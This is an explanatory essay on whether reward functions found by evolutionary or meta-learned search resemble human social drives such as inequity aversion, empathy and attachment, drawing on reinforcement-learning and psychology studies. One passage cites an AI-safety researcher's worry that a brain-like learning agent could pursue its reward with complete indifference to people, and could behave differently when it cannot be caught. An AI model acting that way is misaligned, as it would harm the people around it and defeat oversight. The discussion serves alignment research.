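# Comparing evolved and meta-learned reward functions with human social drives

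## What is a search-discovered reward function, and why compare it with human drives?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a simulated one, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the rule that produces it is called the reward function. Researchers normally write this rule themselves, such as by adding a point for winning a game and subtracting one for hitting a wall. A search-discovered reward function comes from a second, slower process. A program tries many candidate rules, lets agents learn from each one, scores those agents on a separate measure, such as food eaten over a lifetime, and keeps the rules whose agents scored well.

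Some of these searches run on groups of agents, and some of the resulting rewards depend on the other agents. An agent may be rewarded when other agents are in view, or when another agent gains something. Humans have motives that look similar from the outside. Children want a parent near, and most people feel bad when they see someone in pain. A social drive here means an innate reward or penalty triggered by the presence, state or outcomes of other individuals. If agents start to cooperate or huddle, the search may have rediscovered a human social drive, depending on what it has found and what counts as the same drive.

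### A bird and a worm

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple foraging agent, a bird on a three-by-three grid. Walls turn each row into a dead-end corridor, and a worm sits at the far end of one of them. The bird can step in four directions or eat, and it cannot see the worm until it stands on the same square. Eating the worm satiates the bird for one step. The bird then becomes hungry again, and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird lives for 10,000 steps.

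The most obvious reward function for this bird gives 1 whenever it is satiated and 0 the rest of the time. The bird's policy is its learned rule for choosing an action, given what it observes. Its learned value is its own estimate of how much reward an action will lead to later on. This particular bird builds a model of its world by counting what has followed what, and computes its values from that model:

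$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of action *a* in situation *s* is the reward now, plus the value of the best next action, averaged over the situations *s'* that the bird expects based on its counts. The discount γ, here 0.99, gives later reward slightly less weight. The bird takes the action with the highest value.

Reward and learned value both make an animal want things, but the reward function is fixed for life, while values change with experience. A corridor square that gives no reward still gains value if the animal finds worms beyond it. Psychologists argued over a version of this distinction for decades. Clark Hull's drive theory held that only bodily needs such as hunger and pain motivate from birth, and that everything else becomes motivating by association with them. Exploration was hard to explain this way because, as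 Singh and colleagues recount, hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space rather than eat, and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it is useful. The urge to explore also persists when no food ever follows, whereas learned associations generally fade.

Likewise, an agent has a social drive only if the presence of others is itself rewarding to it. An agent without this drive may still seek out others because it has learned that food tends to be where they are.

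### Two loops

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) pointed out that reinforcement learning borrows the idea of reward from animals but doesn't specify where rewards come from. They answered that question with one search nested inside another.

1. The outer search proposes a reward function.
2. An agent with no experience starts life in an environment drawn at random, and learns from that reward function until its life ends. This is the inner learning.
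3. The program computes the agent's fitness from the record of that life. For the bird, fitness is the number of worms eaten. The program repeats this over many environments and takes the average.
4. The search keeps the reward function, alters it or drops it, and the cycle starts again.

The agent never learns from the fitness score directly. It learns only from the reward function, and the score determines whether that reward function survives. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, the optimal reward function is

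$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \{F(h)\}$$

An agent *A* could have any reward function in a set *R*. For each reward function, we draw environments *E* from a distribution *P*, let the agent live in each environment, and record its history *h*. The optimal reward function is the one whose histories have the highest average fitness *F*.

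So a reward function is optimal for a particular kind of learner, in a particular range of environments, among a particular set of candidates. That set deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it depends on which inputs the researchers provide. If the only social input is the distance to the nearest neighbour, the search cannot find a reward for the neighbour's wellbeing. But if the researchers provide every neighbour's payoff, they have already done part of the work of inventing a social preference.

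### Why the best reward is not fitness

Singh and colleagues tested whether the search would end up with fitness itself as the reward, as one might expect. Here, that would mean rewarding the bird for worms. They searched over reward functions with two parts, a reward for being satiated and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

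| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Mean worms eaten per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness as reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating eats about one worm in 10,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that wanders at random. Its model uses only the current observation, so after eating at the end of one corridor, the bird expects food there again. That is the only place the next worm cannot be, and the bird gets stuck. A large reward for doing what it has not done recently makes it visit all three corridors, so it eats more.

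In a second experiment, the agent's food comes in boxes that it must learn to find and open, but the boxes are empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function the search found makes hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box is half-open. The agent therefore spends its early life opening empty boxes, and has already learned how to open them when the food arrives.

The optimal reward function can never do worse than fitness-as-reward, because fitness is one of the candidate rewards. It does better when the agent is limited by a short life, a poor model or bad eyesight, and a reward for some intermediate activity makes up for the limitation. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who make the same argument about people. They say a creature that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, but because nobody understands it fully,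 wanting food and sex has evolutionary value.

The novelty weight is a number that multiplies a recency counter, and the search that found it scored only worms. Most readers will want to call the weight "curiosity". That label may be a good one, but it needs an argument to support it, as does "empathy".

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes using reward functions written by hand instead of an outer search. One of them gives an agent +1 for every related genotype still alive, scaled by genetic similarity. If agents trained this way protect their kin, it is because the researchers chose to reward kin survival. The experiment can usefully test what such a reward leads to, but it cannot show that a search would find one like it.

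### Evolution and meta-gradients

Searches differ in how they produce new candidates. An evolutionary search copies the reward functions that did well, changes the copies at random and discards the rest, so it works without information about how reward affects learning. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) does not even use an explicit score. Its simulated animals breed if they have enough energy and die if they run out. Offspring inherit the parent's reward weights with some noise, and every newborn has to learn its behaviour from scratch.

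Meta-gradient learning calculates how to change the reward function instead of guessing, as evolution does. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) work out how a small change to the reward function would have changed the policy the agent learned, and therefore the agent's lifetime payoff. They then adjust the reward function in the direction that raises that payoff. Following the effect through thousands of learning steps is infeasible, so they stop the calculation early and train a second network to estimate the rest.

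The two loops are not always as separate as this suggests. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved a reward network, a neural network that serves as a reward function. Each agent received an extrinsic reward from the game and an intrinsic reward from this network. But successful agents also passed on their learned policies, so later agents did not start from scratch. Some of the population's cooperation may therefore come from the inherited policies and not from the evolved reward.

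### Two reasons to make the comparison

The older reason is scientific. Nobody can rerun the evolution of human social motives, and Kanagawa and Doya say they simulate evolution because it is difficult to replicate. Wang and colleagues suggest that different evolutionary mechanisms, such as kin selection and reciprocity, might produce different weights in a reward network, and that these differences could hint at where different social biases come from. A simulation can show that a particular kind of reward function can evolve under given pressures in a given kind of learner, but not that human rewards evolved that way. Singh and colleagues say that their computational framework is not a theory of biological reinforcement learning.

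The other reason is practical, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed it furthest. Byrnes expects that artificial general intelligence may eventually come from reinforcement-learning agents built somewhat like the brain. He acknowledges in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that only a small group of researchers still holds this view now that language models dominate the field. Someone would have to supply such an agent's reward function, and Byrnes fears that most choices would produce an agent that pursues its reward with complete indifference to people.

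Byrnes uses human beings as his counterexample. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that is largely hardwired, and Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the hardwired part as the source of the goals and reward signals that shape learning. People learn from those signals and often turn out kind, or at least not ruthless. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls human social instincts an apparent existence proof of suitable reward functions.

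The proof covers only creatures with human bodies who grow up in human cultures, among others of roughly equal power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that the same drives might not produce the same behaviour in a machine, and he argues both sides of whether decency would survive if there were no chance of getting caught. He also wants to leave out some human drives, including status-seeking. He looks for candidate reward functions by working out what the brain's reward circuits compute. An outer search could be a second source of candidates, provided someone can interpret the reward functions it finds.

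### Four kinds of match

"The search found empathy" can mean at least four things, each of which calls for its own evidence:

1. The agents behave as empathic people do.
2. The agents have the same preferences over outcomes, for themselves and for others.
3. The reward function computes reward from the same inputs by the same formula.
4. The computation works by the same mechanism as in the human brain.

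Shared behaviour is the easiest similarity to observe, but it is the weakest evidence of shared motives. In one of the games Wang and colleagues use, agents harvest apples that stop regrowing if too many disappear, and any player can fine another 50 points. An agent that leaves apples for the others may care how they fare, or it may have learned that taking too many leads to fines. Similar group results can also come from different preferences. Groups with evolved reward networks earned about as much as groups with a hand-written reward for inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Yet in one of the two games, Wang and colleagues interpret the evolved weights as simply making other agents' payoffs rewarding.

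Shared preferences also don't determine the reward function. Two agents might both prefer their neighbour to be well fed, but if one computes its reward from the neighbour's actual payoff and the other from the neighbour's smile, they will agree only until somebody fakes a smile. The networks of Wang and colleagues take in every player's true payoff, which no human can access. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and propose using signals more like a smile or a frown as a next step.

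A simulated agent could have exactly the same reward formula as a human without showing how the brain computes it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that social drives depend on innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which must somehow respond to facts such as "Rita thinks I'm stupid". People learn the concepts involved during life, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. A simulated agent avoids this problem if a programmer has wired "payoff of player 3" to a labelled input.

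The inference also fails in the other direction, because two agents with the same reward formula can behave quite differently. Their policies also depend on how long they live, how well they model their world and who their neighbours are. Anyone who claims a match therefore has to show it at the level they claim, and which level matters depends on their purpose. An engineer choosing a reward function for a machine can ignore the hypothalamus, but needs to know the formula well enough to predict what it will reward in untested situations. A biologist who wants to explain why people dislike unfairness also needs the formula, as well as some reason to think that the simulated pressures resemble those our ancestors faced.

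## What would count as inequity aversion, empathy or attachment?

To match a reward function to a human drive, researchers need a description of the drive precise enough that a candidate could fail the comparison. For inequity aversion, economists have an equation and hundreds of estimates of its coefficients. Empathy researchers have no agreed equation, but they have experiments that distinguish one motive from another. Attachment researchers have behavioural criteria, a standard test for infants and a growing body of animal neuroscience.

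### A formula for inequity aversion

In the 1990s economists had a puzzle. People in experiments turned down small shares of a sum of money and paid to punish free riders, yet in competitive markets almost everyone behaved selfishly. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), explained both facts with one assumption. Alongside selfish people there are some who dislike having less than others and also, usually more mildly, dislike having more. The utility of person *i* in a group of *n* people is

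$$U_i(x) = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

Here *x* stands for money payoffs. The α term penalizes being behind, averaged over everyone else, and the β term penalizes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most as large as α and lies between 0 and 1. They consider a β of 1 very implausible, because someone with that value would throw away a dollar just to shrink their own lead. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to cost the other player $1.25.

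In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If a woman with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 is offered $2, her utility from accepting is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing gives her 0, so she refuses. If she is offered $3, her utility from accepting is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she accepts. Her break-even point is $2.50.

Suppose she has $8 and the other player has $2. Her utility is 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2. If she gives away a dollar, it drops to 7 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, so she keeps her money. But if the experimenter triples whatever she gives, giving a dollar leaves her with $7 and the other player with $5. Her utility rises to 7 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, so she gives. The same woman can look spiteful, selfish or generous, depending on whether she has more or less than the other player and how much it costs her to give them a dollar.

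A reward function that matched this formula would have a kink at equality, because another agent's gain would lower the reward if that agent were ahead and raise it if that agent were behind. The reward would also ignore inequality among the others. For someone with $5, the penalty would be the same whether two other people held $7 and $11 or $9 each, because the gaps add up to $8 in both cases.

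The formula scores the final payoffs of a single game, but a reinforcement learner gets a reward at every step. Researchers who build inequity aversion into agents by hand therefore have to choose a period over which to compare payoffs, and the human data provide little basis for that choice.

Selfish behaviour doesn't rule out inequity aversion either. In an example from *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), two responders compete for an offer of 3% of the money, and the deal goes through if either accepts. A responder who hates unfair splits but expects the other to accept can't prevent the unequal outcome, and so might as well take the 3%.

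### How averse people are

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average α, which measures aversion to having less than others, is 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β, which measures aversion to having more than others, is 0.331, with a 95% interval of 0.266 to 0.396. So the average person in these experiments is inequity-averse in both directions.

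The estimates vary widely around the averages. About 40% of the individual α estimates are zero or negative, which means no dislike of being behind. Where a study estimated both coefficients, being behind mattered more than being ahead only about 40% of the time, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed it generally would.

The kind of game matters too. Fehr and Charness report separate averages for dictator games and strategic games, using a slightly larger edition of the same data. In a dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say, so there is nobody to retaliate against. In strategic games, both players make choices.

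| Estimate | α (being behind) | β (being ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Average implied by Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| All games, Nunnari and Pozzi | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| Dictator games only | 0.266 | 0.387 |
| Strategic games only | 0.727 | 0.214 |

According to the formula, a person with the dictator-game α would refuse ultimatum offers below about 17% of the money, and a person with the strategic-game α would refuse those below about 30%. If α measured only a dislike of unequal outcomes, it should not nearly triple when the other player becomes an opponent. α probably also reflects a reaction to how the other player behaves.

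The prevalence of inequality aversion also varies between populations. Fehr and Charness compare studies that sort people into types by their choices. Inequality-averse people make up 7% to 12% of the student samples, but 23% to 68% of the samples drawn from the general population. Selfish people make up 29% to 58% of the student samples and 5% to 20% of the general population samples. A researcher who claims that an evolved reward matches human inequity aversion therefore has to specify which population it matches.

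### Other explanations for fair behaviour

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), pointed out a problem with the games behind the Fehr–Schmidt formula. In an ultimatum game, a player who has just received a stingy offer can hurt the other player only by refusing it, which also reduces inequality. The player may therefore refuse out of dislike of the inequality or anger at the offer.

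They proposed that people mostly care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off. In the notation of the later review, this gives

$$U_i = (1-\lambda)\,x_i + \lambda\left[\delta \min(x_1,\dots,x_n) + (1-\delta)\sum_j x_j\right]$$

The weight λ sets how much a person cares about the group relative to themselves, and δ divides that care between the worst-off member and the group's total. Someone with this utility never minds another person's gain, even when that person is already ahead.

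Charness and Rabin ran 29 small games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, and chose the payoffs so that different motives would lead to different choices. In the dictator games below, player B decides for both players.

| B's options, as (A's payoff, B's payoff) | What inequity aversion favours | Share of Bs who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | (400, 400) | 31% |
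| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | (400, 400) | 52% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | (0, 0), if α is above 1/3 | 0% |

In the middle row, about half the participants paid 25 units to put the other player further ahead of them, which no one with a positive α would do. The bottom row fits the formula just as poorly. With Nunnari and Pozzi's average α, (800, 200) is worth about 200 − 0.467 × 600 = −80 to player B, so the formula predicts that the average person would burn the money, but none of the 36 participants did.

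That doesn't show that refusals in ultimatum games come from anger. Charness and Rabin also offered B the same choice after A had passed up an equal split, and only around one in ten refused. They found clearer evidence of reciprocity in what they call concern withdrawal. When A had done nothing, about half the Bs were willing to pay 25 units to raise A's payoff from 400 to 750. After A had turned down 550 each, only 7% in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley would pay.

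Overall, concern for the total payoff and the worst-off person's payoff fitted the data better than inequity aversion. Counting only the dictator choices where a theory allowed a single answer, this concern predicted 54 of 62 correctly, while inequity aversion predicted 49 of 106. But most of the Barcelona participants were studying economics or business, and non-economists put more weight on equality. Charness and Rabin did not think they had conclusively disproved the rival models. Two decades later, Fehr and Charness, who came from opposite sides of the argument, reviewed the field and concluded that altruism and inequality aversion are both common in the general population.

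Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, doubled the first player's starting allocation in a trust game. The rate at which players chose to share fell from 44.1% to 20.3%. Stringhi takes this as support for inequity aversion, especially a dislike of having less than the other player.

Equality may also be the wrong reference point. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2007) in which pairs made investments with lucky or unlucky rates of return, and one member then divided the combined proceeds. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of participants considered an equal split fair, 38.1% wanted shares in proportion to investment, and 18.4% wanted everyone to keep what they had produced, regardless of luck. A reward network that receives only payoffs as input could match the first group but not the second, because it has no information about what each agent invested.

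### Is it an innate reward?

Everything so far describes what adults choose, but we defined a social drive as an innate reward, and adults may have learned to be fair. In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) let children accept or reject unequal divisions of sweets. Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less than a peer, but older children rejected getting more in only three. On this evidence, a dislike of getting less than others could be innate, while a dislike of getting more looks more like something that some cultures teach.

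The evidence for inequity aversion in other animals is weaker than it once seemed. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues combined studies in which animals accept or reject food, and found no such effect. Capuchin monkeys are famous for refusing cucumber when a neighbour gets grapes, but a monkey that does this may simply have hoped for the grape it can see.

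Brain imaging supports the idea that people find equality rewarding in some form. Tricomi, Rangel and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Evidence for Inequality-Averse Social Preferences*, used a lottery to make one member of each pair richer, then scanned both while they considered further payments. In people who had started poor, the ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward, reacted more strongly to money for themselves, while in people who had started rich it reacted more strongly to money for the other person. Learned preferences activate the same region, though, so the scans don't show whether the reward is innate or learned.

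### Three things called empathy

"Empathy" covers at least three states. Emotional contagion means catching another's feeling, as newborns do when they cry on hearing another newborn cry, presumably with no idea whose distress it is. Personal distress is discomfort that is caused by another's suffering and that leaving would relieve. Empathic concern is wanting the other to be better off.

Personal distress and empathic concern can produce identical helping, but the penalty depends on different things. In personal distress, it depends on the signs of suffering that reach the observer, so walking away works as well as helping and is usually easier. In empathic concern, it depends on how the other person is doing, as far as the observer knows, so walking away does not reduce it.

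Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) tested this difference in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* Forty-four female students watched what they thought was a live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The video was a recording, and Elaine was acting. After two of up to ten rounds, Elaine was visibly suffering and explained that a childhood accident had made shocks especially hard for her. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

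Half the participants knew they had to watch only two rounds, so they could refuse and leave. The other half would have to watch all the remaining rounds. The researchers also tried to vary empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either similar to the participant's or different.

| | Leaving was easy | Leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% took her place | 64% |
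| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Participants in the low-empathy groups mostly helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, as expected if personal distress motivated them. Those in the high-empathy groups helped even when they could stop watching.

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave participants a placebo and described its supposed side effects. Some participants expected the pill to cause warmth and sensitivity, so they attributed their concern to the pill and interpreted the rest of their reaction to Elaine as distress. Others expected unease, so they attributed their distress to the pill and interpreted the rest of their reaction as concern. When leaving was easy, 33% of the distressed group helped, compared with 83% of the concerned group. When leaving was hard, 75% of the distressed group and 58% of the concerned group helped.

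### Objections to Batson

Each group in the first experiment had only 11 people, so the crucial contrast is between 2 helpers in one group and 10 in another. Batson and others later ran many variations with broadly similar results, and most of the argument has been about what those results mean.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. Leaving would not relieve the sadness, so their account explains why high-empathy participants stay and help. In one of their studies, participants who believed that a drug had temporarily frozen their mood helped less, even when they felt empathy. Batson's group replied in 1989 with experiments in which participants expected something else to improve their mood soon. If people helped only to feel better, these participants should have had no need to help, but those with high empathy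 still helped.

Cialdini and colleagues raised a different objection in 1997. The conditions that produce empathy also make people feel that they and the other person overlap. When the researchers controlled for this sense of oneness, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help. Someone who helps because the other person feels like part of themselves is not clearly acting for another's sake. Batson's group disputed the finding, and the two sides never fully settled it.

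The design also has a gap, because participants may go on thinking about Elaine after they leave the laboratory. If they expect this, leaving isn't really an escape, and they might take the shocks to spare themselves the memory. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget what they had heard about a person in need. High-empathy participants still helped, which counts against the objection if they believed the cover story.

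### Byrnes's sympathy reward

The ability to stop thinking about someone is central to a hypothesis by Steven Byrnes. His *Social drives 1* (2025) proposes a "sympathy reward" that is positive when a friend or an admired person seems to feel pleasure and negative when they seem to feel displeasure. It also responds when the observer only believes or imagines that the person feels this way.

Byrnes uses spiders to explain why imagination is needed. A genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the idea that a spider is somewhere behind you. If the sight of the spider alone triggered the penalty, people would learn to avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks a learned predictor sits before the reward signal, so thoughts that resemble seeing a spider also trigger real penalties. The same arrangement would make it painful to think about a friend suffering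 far away.

His sketch of the circuit, from *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), runs as follows:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, and switch on a signal meaning roughly "I am thinking of another person".
2. A predictor, probably in or near the amygdala, learns which thoughts go with that signal, and can then switch it on when nobody is there.
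3. The signal briefly turns attention away from the observer's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents in that fraction of a second is likely to be a simulation of the other person's, and the hypothalamus treats it as such.
4. An innate friend-or-enemy setting decides whether the other's pleasure is rewarding or unpleasant, and the observer's level of arousal sets the strength of the reward.

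Byrnes presents this as a hypothesis. He is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits new, speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where the signal in step 1 would be found.

If Byrnes is right, the reward that makes people kind also gives them a reason to look away from suffering. They can escape the penalty they feel when someone suffers by relieving the suffering, averting their eyes, or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not quite a person, or really fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention than that they look away. Part of his explanation is a separate "approval reward", which makes it pleasant to imagine being the kind of person whom others would admire for their compassion.

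On this account, Batson's high-empathy participants may have stayed because walking out would have felt shameful. Researchers have tried to rule out such motives by keeping the decision private, and high-empathy participants still helped. But the approval reward responds to imagined admiration, so privacy wouldn't remove it. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test with Batson's methods, and a proper test would probably require finding the circuit behind this reward.

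Most laboratory evidence on empathy comes from the cortex. Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned women while they or their partners received painful stimulation, and found that parts of the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases. This shared activity could reflect contagion, distress or concern. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, taught rats to prefer one of two levers and then made the preferred lever shock a neighbour. Many rats switched levers, and the effect disappeared when the researchers deactivated the anterior cingulate. The neighbour's distress was evidently unpleasant for those rats, but they may have switched only to stop the squeaking.

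Klimecki and colleagues (2014) came closer to separating distress from concern in people. They trained participants first to share the feelings of people in distressing videos and then to respond with compassion. The first training made participants feel worse and increased activity in the insula and cingulate. Compassion training increased positive feelings and activity in regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum. If distress and concern are separate rewards, a simulated agent could have one without the other.

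### Attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that infants have an innate system that keeps them close to a particular caregiver, because for most of human history an infant alone was in danger from predators. He rejected the explanation that was standard for much of the twentieth century, which was based on Hull's drive theory and held that a baby comes to love its mother because she feeds it and it learns to associate her with milk.

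Bowlby and his colleague Mary Ainsworth described four marks of attachment. The child tries to stay near a specific person, protests when that person leaves, runs to them when frightened (a "safe haven"), and explores more boldly when they are around (a "secure base"). Bowlby compared the attachment system to a thermostat. How much distance the child tolerates depends on how safe, tired or ill it feels, so an attached child isn't always trying to get closer.

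Harry Harlow tested the feeding theory directly in an experiment described in *The Nature of Love* (1958). He gave each of eight newborn rhesus monkeys access to two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four of the monkeys got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. The monkeys that fed from the wire mother went to it for milk and then returned to the cloth one.

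Harlow's other tests were better evidence of attachment than the preference for cloth, which might only show that monkeys like soft things. When he introduced a frightening mechanical toy, infants used the cloth mother as a safe haven: they ran to it, clung to it and often calmed down enough to look at the toy. In an unfamiliar room they used it as a secure base for exploring, and without it many crouched or froze. Milk played little part in either behavior. The monkeys still grew up with severe social problems, so a cloth surrogate did not provide everything an infant needs.

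Ainsworth's Strange Situation, developed for infants of about a year old, tests for several of Bowlby's marks of attachment in about twenty minutes. The infant and mother enter an unfamiliar playroom. A stranger joins them, and the mother leaves and returns twice, with the infant alone for part of the second absence. Observers pay most attention to the reunions. In *Patterns of Attachment* (1978), Ainsworth and colleagues classified roughly two-thirds of 106 American infants as secure. When the mother returned, these infants sought contact, settled and went back to playing. About a fifth of the infants avoided her, and about an eighth were both clingy and angry.

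Behaviour alone can be misleading. Many avoidant infants seem indifferent when the mother leaves, but Spangler and Grossmann (1993) found that their heart rates rose during separation much as secure infants' did. How infants react to the test also depends on what they are used to. Japanese infants in the 1980s were often extremely upset by it, probably because their mothers rarely left them alone, so strong protest doesn't necessarily mean strong or insecure attachment.

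### Company and bonds in the brain

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, found two groups of neurons in the preoptic part of the mouse hypothalamus. One is active while a mouse is isolated and promotes contact-seeking. The other becomes active at reunion and signals that the mouse has had enough company. Together they work much like hunger and fullness. Satisfying the need for company also required touch, which recalls Harlow's cloth mothers.

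This is some of the best evidence for a hardwired social drive in a mammal, but it shows a drive for company, not attachment, which requires a particular companion. Byrnes likewise lists loneliness and love as probably involving separate circuits.

Prairie voles are better subjects for studying bonds because they form lasting pairs. In the standard test, a vole spends three hours moving freely between its partner and a stranger, and researchers measure how long it huddles with each. From the 1990s onward, researchers found that drugs that block oxytocin receptors stopped voles from developing a preference for their partner, and oxytocin became widely known as the bonding hormone.

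In *Oxytocin Receptor Is Not Required for Social Attachment in Prairie Voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) then used gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptors. The voles still bonded with their partners and cared for their pups. Other systems may have compensated during development, or the earlier drugs may have affected more than the oxytocin receptor. The receptor does seem to matter for some relationships, since Black and colleagues (2025) reported that voles without it were slower to form preferences for familiar companions of the same sex.

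So two voles can pass the same attachment test with different chemistry underneath.

### What would tell each drive from its nearest substitute

No one has shown that any of these drives is a single innate reward in humans. Inequity aversion may be partly a social norm, empathic concern may combine several rewards, and the known circuits for company and bonding come from rodent studies. The table below lists what a reward function would need to resemble each drive, and an observation that would count against the most likely alternative explanation. Inequity aversion has two rows because the alternative explanations differ for having less than others and having more.

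| Drive | Inputs the reward needs | What raises or lowers the reward | Nearest substitute | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion when behind | Own payoff and each other agent's payoff | Falls as others get further ahead | Retaliation for bad treatment | The agent pays to reduce a lead that came from luck, when the leader has done nothing to it |
| Inequity aversion when ahead | Own payoff and each other agent's payoff | Rises as others catch up | Concern for the worst-off | The agent has no preference about which of two poorer agents receives a small gift, where concern for the worst-off favours the poorest |
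| Personal distress | Signs of suffering that reach the agent | Falls with exposure, recovers when exposure ends | Empathic concern | The agent leaves when leaving is cheap, even though it could help |
| Empathic concern | The other's condition, including when out of sight | Rises when the other is better off | Personal distress, or a wish for approval | The agent helps when it could leave and forget, and when nobody would ever know |
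| Attachment | The identity and availability of one individual, and the level of danger | Falls at separation and recovers at reunion, most strongly under threat | A general need for company, or learned value from being fed | A friendly stranger who provides food does not end the distress, but the particular individual does |

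## What did evolution find in games that set individual gain against the group?

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) programmed a version of inequity aversion into simulated agents, which then cooperated in two games where selfish agents had failed. The researchers, all at DeepMind, said they did not yet know whether evolution could produce the same thing. Later that year, Wang and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included some of the same researchers, tested this in the same two games. They published the result at a conference in 2019.

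### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games put five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and earns a point for every apple it collects. It can also fire a beam, which subtracts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the score of the agent it hits.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and their growth slows as waste builds up in a river some distance away. Above a certain level of waste, no apples grow. Every game starts above that level, so an agent has to clean the river before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and while one agent cleans, the others can stay in the field and pick apples.

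In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing a new apple at each step if three or more apples are close by, and a 0.5% chance if only one is. With none nearby, nothing grows there again. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples unpicked, but other agents can take any apple that one leaves.

Hughes and colleagues checked that Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas. They forced some agents to cooperate, for instance by blocking them from picking in sparse patches of Harvest, and forced others to defect by removing their ability to clean in Cleanup. They then compared earnings for each number of cooperators. A group of cooperators earned more than a group of defectors, yet an individual could still gain by defecting. The gain from defecting is immediate, while the harm builds up over many steps, which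 makes it hard for a learning agent to connect the harm to the defection.

### Inequity aversion written by hand

In these games, apples arrive one at a time, and two agents rarely eat on the same step. To compare their earnings, Hughes and colleagues gave each agent *j* a running total of its rewards that fades over time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here *r* is the reward on the current step, γ is the usual discount, and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. At every step, an agent receives its apple reward minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, one for being behind and one for being ahead. Both penalties use these totals instead of payoffs. Every agent can observe everyone's total.

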